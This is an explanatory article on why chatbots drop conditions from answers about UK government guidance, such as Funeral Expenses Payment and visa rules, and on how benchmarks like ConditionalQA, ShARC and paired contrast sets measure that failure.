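# Why chatbots drop the conditions in official guidance, and how benchmarks measure it

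## What a conditional answer is

Public bodies explain their rules on benefits, visas, taxes and permits in official guidance, such as the pages of GOV.UK, the British government's website. Whether someone can get a payment or needs a document often depends on their circumstances. The right reply is then a conditional answer, one that is correct only if one or more stated conditions hold. People also ask chatbots these questions. Chatbots run on language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and so can write fluent replies. They often give an unqualified answer and leave out the condition that would reverse it.

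*Conditional QA* (Sun, Cohen and Salakhutdinov, 2021) presents ConditionalQA, a dataset that pairs GOV.UK pages with questions written by crowd workers. In its first example, Ann, who lives in the UK, needs help with the funeral of her husband, who died of cancer, and asks whether she can be eligible for a Funeral Expenses Payment. The facts Ann gives about herself make up her scenario. If true, they establish that she was his partner, and partners can claim, but they don't establish where the funeral will be or whether his relatives have jobs. The dataset therefore records two answers: "yes", if she is arranging a funeral in the UK, and "no", if another close relative of her husband is in work.

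A condition here is a requirement in the guidance that must be met for the answer to be right, and that the scenario leaves unsettled. If the guidance and the scenario leave nothing open, the answer is deterministic. If Ann had written that she was burying her husband in Jamaica, the answer would be a plain "no", because the payment does not cover funerals there.

The wording of a question can also settle a condition. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) compares two ConditionalQA questions about Lucy, an employee with an upcoming grievance meeting. She may bring a colleague or union representative, or a family member if her employer's procedure allows it. If Lucy asks who can accompany her, a correct answer includes the condition on bringing a family member. The other question is who else can come "if our HR policy allows them to", and a correct answer leaves the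 condition out because the asker has already assumed it is met.

### Five replies to Ann

The paper's example shows two requirements, but the current GOV.UK guide, *Get help with funeral costs (Funeral Expenses Payment)*, has three, and Ann must meet them all. She must get certain benefits, meet the rules on her relationship with the person who died, and be arranging a funeral in the UK, the European Economic Area or Switzerland. Her message doesn't mention benefits. Suppose she gets none of the qualifying ones.

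A bare "yes" then costs her the most. A claimant must be contractually liable for the funeral, according to *ADM Chapter L3*, part of the manual that staff at the Department for Work and Pensions use to decide claims. So Ann would normally sign with the funeral director before learning that her claim had been refused, and the bill would be in her name. Such a bill can take several years to pay off, as it did in the House of Lords case *Kerr v Department for Social Development (Northern Ireland)* (2004). Thomas Kerr, who lived on benefits, took responsibility for his brother's funeral in 1999. The department refused his claim, and he paid the undertakers in instalments. The judges eventually ruled that he should have the money.

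If the reply is "yes, provided that you get Universal Credit, Pension Credit or another of the listed benefits, and that the funeral is in the UK, the EEA or Switzerland", Ann can read it in a minute and find out that she does not qualify before she signs anything. But the reply has to include every open condition. A reply modelled on the published example, "yes, if you're arranging a funeral in the UK", looks careful but omits the condition about benefits, so it leaves her with the same debt as a bare "yes".

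The third possibility is to give both branches, including when the answer is "no". This takes longer to read, but it helps someone who is unsure which branch applies to her. Here it does Ann no harm, as long as the "no" branch mentions benefits. However, a branch that doesn't apply to her can do harm, and the "no" in the published example seems to be one. The annotators' reading is natural, because the sentence about relatives in work is on the GOV.UK page directly below a list that begins with partners. Yet *ADM Chapter L3* instructs staff not to consider the tests on relatives when the claimant is the surviving partner. Lord Hope wrote in the House of Lords case that a partner faces "no further filters" of this kind. The Child Poverty Action Group, a charity, gives the same exemption in *Funeral expenses payments*. If Ann did get Universal Credit and her brother-in-law had a job, she could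 read the "no" branch, give up, and miss the deadline six months after the funeral.

The chatbot can instead ask a clarifying question, which seeks a fact it needs before answering. It could ask Ann whether she gets any of these benefits and where the funeral will take place. She would have to send one more message, but could then get a much firmer answer. This works only if the chatbot picks the right question, because Ann can't be expected to mention her benefits if she has no idea that they count. The House of Lords reasoned similarly that claimants must supply the facts they know, but the department knows which ones matter and so must ask for them. A chatbot has no such legal duty, but it has the same practical reason to ask.

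A chatbot can also abstain, which means it declines to answer or says it doesn't know. Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, describe a commercial question-answering service that handles 5.3 million chats a month. They prefer "I don't know" to a confident wrong answer, but they reject models that abstain too often. If the chatbot abstained, Ann would not end up with a debt, but she would have to get help from a helpline instead.

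### True sentences and four forms of the failure

A longer version of the bare "yes" might say, "Funeral Expenses Payment can help with burial and cremation fees. The partner of the person who died can claim it. It can include up to £1,000 for other costs, such as the coffin." Each sentence is true according to the overview in *Get help with funeral costs (Funeral Expenses Payment)* and the eligibility rules, but Ann, who doesn't get a qualifying benefit, would still think she could have the money.

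Leaving out a condition differs from two better-known errors. A chatbot that offers Ann a "widow's burial grant" has invented a fact. A chatbot that tells her she qualifies through Child Tax Credit has probably drawn on an old page. An earlier copy of *Get help with funeral costs (Funeral Expenses Payment)* lists that credit among the qualifying benefits, but the current one does not. Checking claims against the source catches the first error, and updating the source fixes the second. Neither helps much when the source is current and contains every claim in the reply, but the reply leaves out a condition.

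The failure takes four main forms:

- A condition omitted: "As his wife, you can get the payment", with no word about benefits.
- A fact assumed: "You were his partner, so the rules about other relatives don't affect you", when Ann has not said whether the couple lived together.
- An exception missed: "You're coming for under six months, so you don't need a tuberculosis test", to a woman applying for a visa as a fiancée.
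- A list cut short: "You need your passport, proof of funds and proof of a permanent address abroad", to a visa applicant who also needs a tuberculosis test.

The assumed fact in the second example is easy to overlook because "husband" and "partner" sound interchangeable, but under *ADM Chapter L3* a wife who was estranged from her husband and living apart from him does not count as his partner. She might still claim as a close friend, but the tests on relatives would then apply, and the "no" branch that was wrong for most widows could be right for her. Ann's "lives in the UK" leaves a similar gap, because people in Scotland apply for a different benefit, the Funeral Support Payment. Omission and assumption also overlap in practice. When a chatbot doesn't mention benefits, the reply alone doesn't show whether it left out the condition or assumed the user met it.

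The shortened list comes from another example in the ConditionalQA paper. A parent wants to spend a year in the UK with a child who is studying there, and asks which documents the visa application needs. The answer lists three documents without conditions: a passport, proof of funds and proof of a permanent address outside the UK. It also lists tuberculosis test results, which only applicants from certain countries need. A reply with only the first three documents is complete for some parents, but others would pay the fee, now £637 according to *Parent of a Child Student visa*, and apply without the test results they need.

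### How guidance pages carry conditions

The writers of GOV.UK pages mark most conditions with a handful of stock phrases, and two of these do most of the logical work. "All of the following" joins requirements with "and", so that one failure is enough for a "no". "One or more of the following" joins them with "or", so that one success is enough. The funeral guide puts the second inside the first. With the details trimmed, its rule is:

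eligible = (Universal Credit or income-related Employment and Support Allowance or Pension Credit or Housing Benefit) and relationship and place of funeral

Ann's scenario makes "relationship" true, provided that she counts as his partner. The bracket and the last term are still unknown, so her answer should include both as conditions. If she adds that she gets Housing Benefit, the bracket becomes true and nobody needs to ask about Pension Credit. If she adds that the funeral will be in Jamaica, the rule is false whatever benefits she gets. The correct answer from the same page can therefore have two conditions, one or none, depending on what the person has already said.

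Alternative routes and exceptions complicate this. An alternative route lets someone qualify without meeting the main requirement. For instance, a separate sentence below the list of benefits extends the payment to some people with a Support for Mortgage Interest loan. An exception reverses a rule for some people it would otherwise cover. Exceptions often appear some distance from the rule, so a reader who stops at the first list will miss them.

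*Tuberculosis tests for visa applicants* is a small example of all this. The opening rule requires a test if the person is coming for six months or more, has lived in a listed country for six months or more, and was living in a listed country within the last six months. The next sentence extends the requirement to some people on shorter stays, including fiancés and fiancées. The heading for people who need no test, such as accredited diplomats and people coming on a scheme to support those from Ukraine, appears only after the paragraphs on chest x-rays. The list of countries is in a separate part of the guide.

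The parent in the visa example mentions a year's stay, which settles only the first requirement. The rest depends on where people have lived, so asking about nationality would not settle it. The rule does not apply to a Kenyan who has spent the last ten years in France, but it does apply to a French citizen who has spent the last year in Kenya.

Some phrases signal a condition without stating it. The documents page of *Student visa* lists tuberculosis test results under "You may also need to provide", with no explanation on that line of who needs them. Official guidance can also be less complete than the rules behind it. The funeral guide's eligibility page has three headline requirements, whereas *ADM Chapter L3* has seven conditions for claimants on Universal Credit. Part of the difference is layout, since the time limit and the Scottish scheme are covered elsewhere in the guide. But the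 eligibility page does not mention that the dead person must have ordinarily lived in the UK, or that a funeral in the EEA counts only for claimants with certain work or residence rights. A chatbot could reproduce every condition on the page and still miss one that the department applies.

### Benchmarks, exact match and F1

Many chatbots use a store of documents as well as the language model's training to answer questions. A search component first picks out passages that seem relevant, and the model then writes a reply from them. Engineers call the first step retrieval and the whole process retrieval-augmented generation. In the service that Casey and colleagues describe, the instructions restrict the model to the passages it receives and give it a way to signal that it cannot answer. A condition can be lost at either step. The search may return the opening rule on tuberculosis tests without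 the exceptions, or the model may receive both and write only the rule.

Researchers measure how often this happens with a benchmark, which consists of a fixed set of test questions, an answer key with the reference answers and their conditions, and a method for scoring replies against the key. Exact match (EM), one of two scores used throughout this work, gives credit only when the prediction is identical to the reference answer. For example, one ConditionalQA question asks how long a decision on a traffic-ticket appeal will take, and the reference answer is "4 weeks". A prediction of "4 weeks" scores 1, while "within 4 weeks" scores 0, although few people would call it wrong.

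F1 is more forgiving. It combines precision, how much of what was given is right, with recall, how much of what is right was given, and takes their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

"Within 4 weeks" has three words, two of which are in the key, so its precision is 2/3. It contains both words of the key, so its recall is 1. Its F1 is 0.8, which seems a fairer mark than 0.

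The same leniency is less appropriate for the visa documents. Suppose a scorer counts whole documents, and a chatbot lists the passport, the funds and the address but leaves out the tuberculosis test. Precision is 3/3, recall is 3/4, and F1 is about 0.86. An all-or-nothing exact match on the list would be 0, though ConditionalQA's own version gives part credit for an incomplete list. The 0 is more accurate for a parent who has spent the past year in Kenya, because that parent needs the test.

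Both scores also depend on what the answer key contains. In another ConditionalQA question, someone whose application to cut down a tree was refused 20 days ago asks whether they can still appeal. The reference answer is "yes", provided they appeal before the tree replacement notice takes effect. A bare "yes" gets full marks if only the answer is scored, so Sun and colleagues also report a score that takes the conditions into account, on which it gets zero.

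## How questions with conditional answers are collected

ShARC, short for Shaping Answers with Rules through Conversation, was a forerunner of ConditionalQA. Saeidi, Bartolo and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretation of Natural Language Rules in Conversational Machine Reading*, built it from short passages on ten websites, most of them run by governments in the UK, the US and Australia. When it isn't known whether the user meets a condition, a system working on ShARC asks them, whereas a system working on ConditionalQA has to state the condition alongside the answer.

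### Short rules and clarifying questions in ShARC

In the ShARC paper's main example, someone who works for an employer in Canada asks whether they have to keep paying National Insurance, the UK's social security contribution. They do for the first 52 weeks abroad if the employer is outside the European Economic Area. A system can treat the employer condition as met if it has the information that Canada is outside the area. But the scenario doesn't include how long the person has been away, so the system should ask, "Have you been working abroad 52 weeks or less?" If the person replies "yes", the answer to their original question is also "yes".

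Each test item consists of a question, a rule text, a scenario, and any earlier clarifying questions with the user's replies. The system doesn't have to search for the rule. It can answer "yes" or "no", ask a clarifying question, or mark the rule text as irrelevant.

Saeidi and colleagues worried that a person who wrote the question, scenario and dialogue together would favour "yes" replies or focus on the first condition in the text, so they split the work into four stages. Software first cut the web pages into rule texts by grouping paragraphs and bulleted lists. Expert annotators then wrote one question for each rule text, deliberately too vague to answer without more facts. In the third stage, crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, acted as advisers and asked clarifying questions, while a program replied "yes" or "no" at random. Other workers filled in the branches that the random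 replies had missed, so that each question had a complete tree of possible dialogues.

In the last stage, a worker saw some of the questions and replies from a tree and wrote a scenario to fit them. Given the question "Are you working or preparing for work?" and the reply "no", one worker described being laid off and not yet able to look for another job. Each worker also had to fit in a question from an unrelated dialogue, because real users mention facts that don't matter. In a sample of 100 scenarios, about half settled a condition only indirectly. For example, "My girlfriend is having a baby by her ex" answers "Are you the baby's father?"

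A single rule text can produce several test items. Under the text on Statutory Maternity Leave, for example, an applicant qualifies if she is an employee, not a "worker", and gives her employer the correct notice. The adviser might first ask whether she is an employee. If she says no, the answer is "no". If she says yes, the adviser asks whether she gave the correct notice, and her reply determines the answer. These possible exchanges form a tree with five points at which a system must respond, two with a question and three with a final answer. Each point is a separate item. If her scenario already mentions that she is an employee, the system should skip the first question and ask about the notice.

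This process turned 948 rule texts from 264 sources into 6,058 items, and adding the 6,637 scenarios increased the number further. Saeidi and colleagues also paired some rule texts with questions or scenarios from elsewhere in the collection, so systems would have to recognise irrelevant material. After they removed items that made no sense, 32,436 remained. At the rates they report, the workers' pay came to only about $1,800, and the work took two weeks. Experts approved 89 of 100 scenarios by workers who had passed a qualification test and further checks, but only 38 of 100 by workers who had not.

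The trees also made some answers easy to guess. In the maternity example, the final answer always matches the user's last reply. The same is true of any rule that joins its requirements only with "and" or only with "or", as long as the clarifying questions are worded in the same direction as the rule. Verma, Sharma and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Conversational QA*, found this match in 74.6% of the training items with a yes/no answer. Their short program, which used this and three similar patterns, nearly matched the neural models of the time. Researchers still use ShARC, for instance in *Few-shot Policy (de)composition in Conversational Question Answering* (2025), so they need to check that a system with a good score did more than exploit these patterns.

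*Reasoning over Logically Interacted Conditions for Question Answering* (2022) explains that the answer key also has only one clarifying question for each point, even if several conditions are open. In 62.8% of the cases Verma and colleagues could check, that question was about the first requirement in the passage that had not yet come up. A system that asked the maternity applicant about notice before employment status could therefore lose marks for an equally useful question.

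Adding scenarios to finished trees also caused errors. Saeidi and colleagues assumed that a scenario affects only the clarifying questions it was written from, but it can also answer others. Experts found mistakes in 12 of 100 items where this could occur, then inspected such items in the development and test sets by hand. Xiao and Cai still found two development items with identical inputs but different responses marked as correct.

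ShARC gives some evidence that clarifying questions help people. In a user study with 100 scenarios, people who only answered an assistant's questions reached the right conclusion 93% of the time, compared with 68% for people who read the rule themselves. Those who answered questions were also about twice as fast. The assistant used the reference questions and answers, so these results show what is possible with an adviser that makes no mistakes. An actual chatbot would do less well.

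### How Sun and colleagues built ConditionalQA

Sun and colleagues objected mainly that ShARC has only yes/no questions about passages of a few sentences, and that its conversations are artificial because workers wrote them with the rule in front of them. The version of their paper published the following year, Sun, Cohen and Salakhutdinov's *ConditionalQA* (2022), notes that the two datasets draw on the same UK government website. But ConditionalQA uses whole guides from the site, and its questions are all new.

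They downloaded the guides and kept only the headings, paragraphs, list items and table rows, stored as a flat list in their original order. They left out common sections that they judged to contain nothing crucial, such as "How to Apply", and dropped guides with fewer than three sections. This left 652 documents averaging 1,358 tokens (words or pieces of words). The longest has 9,230.

This format stores "All of the following" and each bullet below it as separate elements, so only their order shows that they belong together. The dataset also leaves out the application sections, so a deadline that a guide gives only under "How to Apply" can't be a condition of any answer.

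The questions came from crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Sun and colleagues found that the questions improved significantly when the team accepted only workers in the UK, who knew the policies better. Workers saw only the guide's table of contents and first subsection, which usually gives an overview. They first named three attributes of people the policy might help or regulate. Then they wrote a scenario in which they would want to read the guide, added a question, and marked which attributes they had mentioned. The attributes made the scenarios much more specific. For each guide, two or three workers wrote two questions each, for a total of 3,617.

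A separate group of workers found the answers. This was harder because it meant reading the whole guide closely, so Sun and colleagues trained them one to one. The workers first marked as evidence the page elements relevant to the question. They then typed every answer they found, or marked the question as not answerable. For each answer, they could select pieces of the evidence as conditions, but only if the scenario had not already settled them. Ann's "yes" therefore has the element about a funeral in the UK as its condition, but not the one about relationships.

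Another group then reviewed several workers' annotations of a question, removing irrelevant evidence and merging the answers. Sun and colleagues report that this significantly improved the quality. But because the reviewers were asked to deselect and merge, the step was better suited to removing a superfluous condition than to restoring one that everybody had missed. After this step, 3,102 questions remained, about 500 fewer than at the start. Much of the loss probably came from the answering stage, where workers could reject bad questions. Another 325 questions, made by moving a condition into the scenario, brought the total to 3,427.

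### What the 3,427 questions contain

| Answers in the key | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic answers only | 2,475 | How long will a decision on a traffic-ticket appeal take? |
| One answer, with conditions | 390 | Can I still appeal against a refusal to let me cut down a tree? |
| Several answers, each with conditions | 173 | How much can I be fined for not clearing up after my dog? |
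| Several answers, only some with conditions | 240 | Which documents do I need for this visa? |
| No answer in the guide | 149 | Am I eligible for a tax reduction? |

The three middle rows cover the 803 questions with conditional answers, or 23% of the dataset. That share depends on how much information the crowd workers put in their scenarios and on which guides Sun and colleagues kept, so it is not an estimate of how often members of the public need a conditional answer.

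The 803 questions have 1,090 conditional answers in total, of which 672 have a single condition and 418 have several. Only 122 of the 1,751 yes/no questions are like Ann's, where the key contains both a "yes" and a "no" under different conditions. A further 1,527 questions call for text from the guide, such as a period, an amount or a document.

Sun and colleagues split the dataset by document, so all the questions about one guide are in the same part. Otherwise a model could learn the funeral rules from a training question and then be tested on the same rules.

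| Part | Documents | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 436 | 2,338 |
| Development | 59 | 285 |
| Test | 136 | 804 |

The documents add up to 631, 21 fewer than the 652 collected. The paper doesn't explain the gap, but perhaps the missing 21 were left with no usable questions.

Carnegie Mellon University, where the dataset originated, offers the test questions for download without their answers. Researchers who want to mark replies themselves can use the development set, as Xiao and Cai did. According to *KGCaRe* (2026), a paper on a method that also uses this set, only 63 of its 285 questions are conditional, so each one moves a score on that group by 1.6 percentage points. The *KGCaRe* experiments leave out the 14 questions that have no answer, so they can't show whether a system abstains when it should.

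### Gains and costs of the design

Because the people who wrote the questions couldn't see the guide, their scenarios were incomplete in a fairly natural way. *TyDi QA* (2020), a multilingual question-answering benchmark, explains that people who don't know the answer tend to ask underspecified questions, such as "What is sugar made from?", which could be about chemistry or plants. They also use different words from the text that contains the answer, so a system can't succeed just by matching words. The same is true of someone who asks a chatbot about a benefit for the first time.

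But the crowd workers knew some of the rules. In the paper's version of the funeral guide, the requirement to hold the funeral in the UK is in the overview, which workers saw, so the worker who wrote Ann's scenario had probably read it before leaving it out. A widow who has never seen the guide might leave out the same fact and much more. The list of attributes also steered workers towards facts that the policy covers. Real scenarios are therefore likely to leave more conditions open, although the dataset alone can't show how many more. Because workers couldn't see the rest of the guide, some of their questions have no answer in it. These questions are still useful for testing whether a system will abstain.

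Restricting conditions to whole page elements lets a program score a system by checking whether it picked the same items from the list as the annotators. If annotators could write conditions in their own words, somebody would have to judge whether "the burial must take place in Britain" matches "you're arranging a funeral in the UK". Sun and colleagues considered selecting whole elements hard enough for models and left the selection of exact phrases to future work.

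However, an element can contain more than the condition. In the question about the dog, the answer is the on-the-spot fine, and its condition is the whole bullet, which contains both the amount and the words "on the spot". An element can also combine two requirements. According to one sentence in *Get help with funeral costs (Funeral Expenses Payment)*, a claim may fail if a close relative is in work or is not getting a qualifying benefit. If a man arranging his sister's funeral writes that their only other close relative, a brother, is out of work, we still don't know whether the brother gets a qualifying benefit. An annotator can't select only that part of the sentence, and must select all of it or none of it.

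The list of conditions also doesn't record whether the user must meet all of them or only one. If Ann's benefits are unknown, an annotator working from the current guide could select the bullet "you get certain benefits" or the four bullets that name those benefits. Any one of the four would be enough for her. The published "yes" for the Equity Loan, a government loan towards a newly built home, lists two bullets in the same format, but both have to be true. A system can therefore match the answer key perfectly even if it can't distinguish between needing to meet one condition and needing to meet them all.

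Trained crowd workers chose the conditions, and Sun and colleagues warn that the answers do not come from legal professionals and are not for legal use. The "no" in Ann's example does not account for the exemption for partners. A benefits adviser would probably have left the "no" out, because that exemption was already in *The Social Fund Maternity and Funeral Expenses (General) Regulations 2005*, 16 years before the dataset appeared.

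There is still a good argument for restricting annotators to the guide. They had the same question, scenario and document that a model receives, so a model does not lose marks for failing to apply a regulation it was not given. A high score therefore shows that a model reads a guide much as careful lay readers do, but not whether the Department for Work and Pensions would pay Ann.

It is also hard to tell how consistent those lay readers were. For ShARC, three workers who independently annotated the same point agreed on whether to say "yes", say "no" or ask a question 72.3% of the time. Sun and colleagues give no comparable figure for ConditionalQA. In the closest substitute, new annotators read the instructions and ten examples, then answered 80 of the questions. On the conditional questions, they scored only 48.3 out of 100 for exact answers with the right conditions. They had less training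 than the original annotators, which may partly explain the low score, but the result suggests that people can easily disagree about which elements count as conditions.

The guidance has also changed since Sun and colleagues collected it. In the Equity Loan example, a first-time buyer aged 26 asks whether they are eligible. The answer key lists "yes" for buyers who can afford the fees and interest and whose home comes from an eligible builder, and "no" for anyone who has had a sharia mortgage. Applications closed on 31 October 2022, according to Own Your Home's *Closed – Help to Buy*, so a chatbot that answered "yes" today would be wrong however carefully it stated the conditions. This does not affect the original test, because each question comes with a stored copy of its guide. But a chatbot that searches the live website could lose marks on the same questions for giving up-to-date answers.

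## Rewriting the user's scenario to change the answer

The last 325 questions in ConditionalQA came from editing the scenarios of questions that annotators had already answered. Workers saw a question with a conditional answer, along with its scenario, conditions and evidence. They picked one condition and edited the scenario to reflect it. Annotators then worked out the answers and conditions for the new version from scratch. Sun and colleagues wanted models to learn how a small difference between two users can change the answer or its conditions.

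They chose the questions for this step at random and took only what they call a small portion, to avoid distorting the dataset. But the finished dataset has 803 conditional questions, so unless workers rewrote some questions more than once, they rewrote at least 40% of the original conditional ones.

Each rewrite changes a single condition. Sun and colleagues thought it impractical to write every condition into a scenario. Their reason, given in the published version of their paper, is that someone with a complicated question can't list every detail that matters. A scenario for Ann that settles all seven conditions in *ADM Chapter L3* might read: "Ann lives in Leeds and gets Universal Credit. She lived with her husband, who had always been in the UK, until he died. She has signed the funeral director's contract, the burial is in Leeds, and she is claiming a month after it." Ann could not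 write that herself, though someone with the manual open could do it in a few minutes. So a benchmark with complete scenarios is feasible, at least for one benefit at a time, but the users in it would be unusually well informed.

### Ann's question rewritten

The table shows Ann's original scenario and three edits to it. The middle column follows the annotators' reading of the page in 2021. The last column follows the three headline requirements in *Get help with funeral costs (Funeral Expenses Payment)*, plus the manual's exemption for surviving partners, and assumes Ann counts as her husband's partner.

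| Ann's scenario | On the annotators' reading | Under the current rules |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "Yes" if the funeral is in the UK; "no" if a close relative is in work | "Yes" if she gets a qualifying benefit and the funeral is in the UK, the EEA or Switzerland |
| Adds "the funeral will be in Leeds" | "Yes"; "no" if a close relative is in work | "Yes" if she gets a qualifying benefit |
| Adds "his brother has a job" | "No" | Same as for the original |
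| Adds "the funeral will be in Jamaica" | "No" | "No" |

The Leeds edit, like those made by ConditionalQA's workers, settles one condition and leaves the rest of the question open. It also exposes a gap in the original answer key, which left the relatives out of the conditions for "yes" even though, on the annotators' reading, that answer had always depended on them. If somebody deleted only the settled condition, the key would contain an unconditional "yes" and a "no" that applies if a relative works, so both answers would apply to a widow with a working brother-in-law. An annotator who works out the answer again from the guide has a chance to notice the gap.

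On the annotators' reading, the brother's job triggers the exception, and the answer becomes a plain "no". Under the rules the department applies, his job changes nothing, because Ann is the surviving partner. If the claimant were instead burying a brother who had no partner, the same added sentence could make her ineligible for the payment. So the edit alone isn't enough to tell whether the answer should change.

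### Why pairs test more than single questions

Suppose Ann's scenario is complete except for the place of the funeral. The answer is "yes" if the burial is in Leeds and "no" if it is in Jamaica. A program that answers "yes" to everything gets one of these two questions right, so it scores 50% by question. It scores 0 by pair, where it has to get both right to earn any credit. A program that tosses a coin scores about 50% by question and 25% by pair.

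Models can often gain points on real test sets by giving the same answer every time. For example, always answering "yes" scores 62.2% on ConditionalQA's yes/no questions, according to Sun and colleagues. Paired scoring removes that advantage, as long as the original and rewritten scenarios in each pair have different answers.

The idea is older than ConditionalQA. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, proposed that the makers of a dataset should edit some of its test items slightly, usually so that the right answer changes, and give credit for a set only if the model gets every item in it right. They did this for ten datasets and found that models scored up to 25% lower on the edited items than on the originals. *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (2023) defines the resulting score as the share of sets in which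 every answer is right:

pair score = pairs with both answers right / all pairs

Two models with the same ordinary score can have different pair scores. Suppose each model answers 160 of 200 questions correctly, and the questions form 100 pairs. If the first model's 40 mistakes fall together in 20 pairs, its pair score is 80%. If the second model's mistakes fall in 40 different pairs, its pair score is 60%. Users of the second model would have more reason to worry that it had overlooked what they told it, because it gets one version right and the other wrong in 40 pairs, while the first model never does.

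When answers are conditional, the scorer has to check the conditions as well as the "yes" or "no". When ConditionalQA's workers moved a condition into a scenario, the answer often stayed "yes" with one fewer condition attached. A chatbot that gives a bare "yes" to both versions would therefore pass if only the answers were scored. When conditions are scored too, a chatbot that recites every condition on the page also fails the pair, because it repeats one that the user has just settled. The dataset contains the material for this test, but Carnegie Mellon University's *What is ConditionalQA?*, which hosts the leaderboard, gives scores with and without conditions and none by pair.

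A high pair score doesn't prove that a model has a boundary right. Gardner and colleagues point out that edited items can reveal errors at the boundary but can't rule them out, because nobody can write every possible edit. The score is even weaker evidence if the model was trained on similar pairs. *Can a Cacheable Decision Model Follow Rules?* (2026) tested a small decision model on 150 pairs of situations that differed in one condition, such as whether an exception applied. The model got both situations right in 30% of pairs before training on similar pairs and in 98.7% afterwards. The paper doesn't call this rule-following, because the model may have learned a pattern that fits the pairs without using the rule it was given. One way to check would be to keep Ann's scenario the same and edit the guide.

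### Walking to the car wash

The most detailed recent study of such pairs, *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), starts from a question that spread on social media in February 2026, which asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Most chatbots recommended walking, although the car has to be there. Li and colleagues call the need to bring the car a hidden constraint, meaning a requirement that the question doesn't mention and the reader has to infer. Ann's conditions, by contrast, are stated in a guide. But in both cases a model can give the right answer just because it usually gives that answer, and Li and colleagues wanted to know how often that happens.

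A model that always recommends driving gets the car-wash question right. Its error shows only when the scenario is changed so that the car doesn't need to be there, for instance when someone is going to the car wash to buy a gift card and could easily walk.

Their first benchmark, the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), has 500 prompts. In 142 there is a hidden constraint, 141 are rewrites without it, and 30 are controls with no conflict. The rest vary how strong the misleading cue is or how openly the prompt hints at the constraint. The cue can be that an option is close, quick or cheap, or that its name sounds right, as with a petrol station for a tyre repair. The constraints fall into five families. Li and colleagues ran each prompt ten times on each of 14 models, and the last column gives the models' average accuracy when the constraint applied.

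| Family | Hidden constraint | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | An object must be at the destination | The car at the car wash | 61.5% |
| Capability | The means must be able to do the job | Nobody can carry a sofa home on foot | 91.0% |
| Validity | A precondition must hold | A car with a flat tyre can't be driven | 93.3% |
| Scope | The place must offer the service | A petrol station may not repair tyres | 83.9% |
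| Procedural | A step or time window must be met | The shop is closed | 81.7% |

Across all five families, the models averaged 84.2%, from 70.6% for GPT-OSS-120B to 93.5% for Kimi K2.5. On the rewrites without the constraint, the average fell to 73.9%, and 11 of the 14 models did worse. Li and colleagues decided that this benchmark could not establish whether a cautious habit caused the drop, because their rewrites had changed more than the constraint. In one, a person who needs a car wash before a road trip becomes a person collecting a gift card for a friend's birthday, which changes the errand, the reason for it and the length of the message. When they audited 100 pairs, only four met their standard for a minimal edit, and the two versions differed by 10.2 words on average.

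A second benchmark, CORE-100, contains 100 pairs of scenarios that differ by a word or two. In one pair, a couch that is too heavy to carry becomes a lamp. Five people judged each version, and at least four had to agree on the better action. Two auditors also had to agree that only the intended fact had changed. Of 141 candidate scenarios, 41 were left out. The work needed to produce 100 usable pairs about everyday errands suggests that equally well-controlled pairs about benefits would also take a lot of work.

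Li and colleagues then ran ten models in July 2026, seven times on each prompt, with a forced choice between two options. Their main score, selectivity, is the difference between two rates:

selectivity = rate of choosing the cautious option when the constraint applies − the same rate when it does not

A model that always answers "drive" has a selectivity of 1 − 1 = 0, and one that always answers "walk" also scores 0. A perfect model scores 1 − 0 = 1.

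| Model | Cautious option, constraint applies | Cautious option, constraint removed | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a constraint, so an ordinary benchmark would rank it first. But it came fourth of the ten models on selectivity, because it often applied constraints that were no longer there. All ten models made that mistake more often than they missed a real constraint, and only DeepSeek V4 Pro was more selective than the human raters. The human score is somewhat inflated, because the same ratings also determined which scenarios to keep. Presence constraints were again the exception, with models choosing the cautious option in only 73% of cases, compared with 92% or more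 in the other families.

An experiment by Li and colleagues on seven models with public weights suggests why. They varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and measured how strongly each model preferred walking, both to a car wash and to a coffee shop. The preference for walking faded with distance in much the same way for both errands, and making the destination a car wash only shifted it towards driving by a roughly constant amount. If the need for the car had governed the decision, distance would not have affected the car-wash answer. GPT-OSS-120B got the original question right simply because it had little preference for walking.

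Paired scoring also gave a different result for an apparent fix. When Li and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions before answering, the share of HOB prompts it got right all ten times rose from 65.8% to 74.8%. On CORE-100, the same instruction lowered its selectivity by 0.04. Only one of twelve planned comparisons between prompts and models showed a reliable improvement, and it was small.

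These results don't transfer directly to official guidance, because the models had no document to read and a forced choice leaves no room for "yes, if". But the results do point to a mistake that a test with only open conditions would miss. A chatbot could learn to add "if the funeral is in the UK" to every answer about funeral payments. It would do well on Ann's original question, but it would still add the condition after she had said the funeral was in Leeds.

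### Changes that should leave the answer alone

Some facts about a person don't affect whether they qualify for a benefit, so changing those facts should not change the answer. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, tested this with two questions about each of 50 US government benefits, one from someone who was eligible and one from someone who was not. ChatGPT drafted the scenarios, and the researchers checked them against the requirements on USAGov, the US government's information website.

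Kearney and colleagues put a real conversation between a person and a chatbot in front of each question, without changing the question's wording or adding a sentence about the user's gender or ethnicity. The conversations came from a public collection of 8,011, by 1,396 people whose demographic details are on record. Any difference between groups would therefore come from what people had written earlier, including their style and any personal details they had mentioned. The researchers then measured how likely the model was to answer "yes" or "no", and used a statistical model to separate the effect of gender from those of age, ethnicity and type of conversation.

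The two models tested, Llama3 with 70 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 32 billion, were less likely to tell women and non-binary people that they were eligible than to tell men, even though gender played no part in the eligibility rules. The average effect was small, apparently at most about 0.1 in log odds, which would lower a 50% chance of being told "you are eligible" to about 47.5%. Both models are well behind current ones, so the size and even the direction of the effect may be different today.

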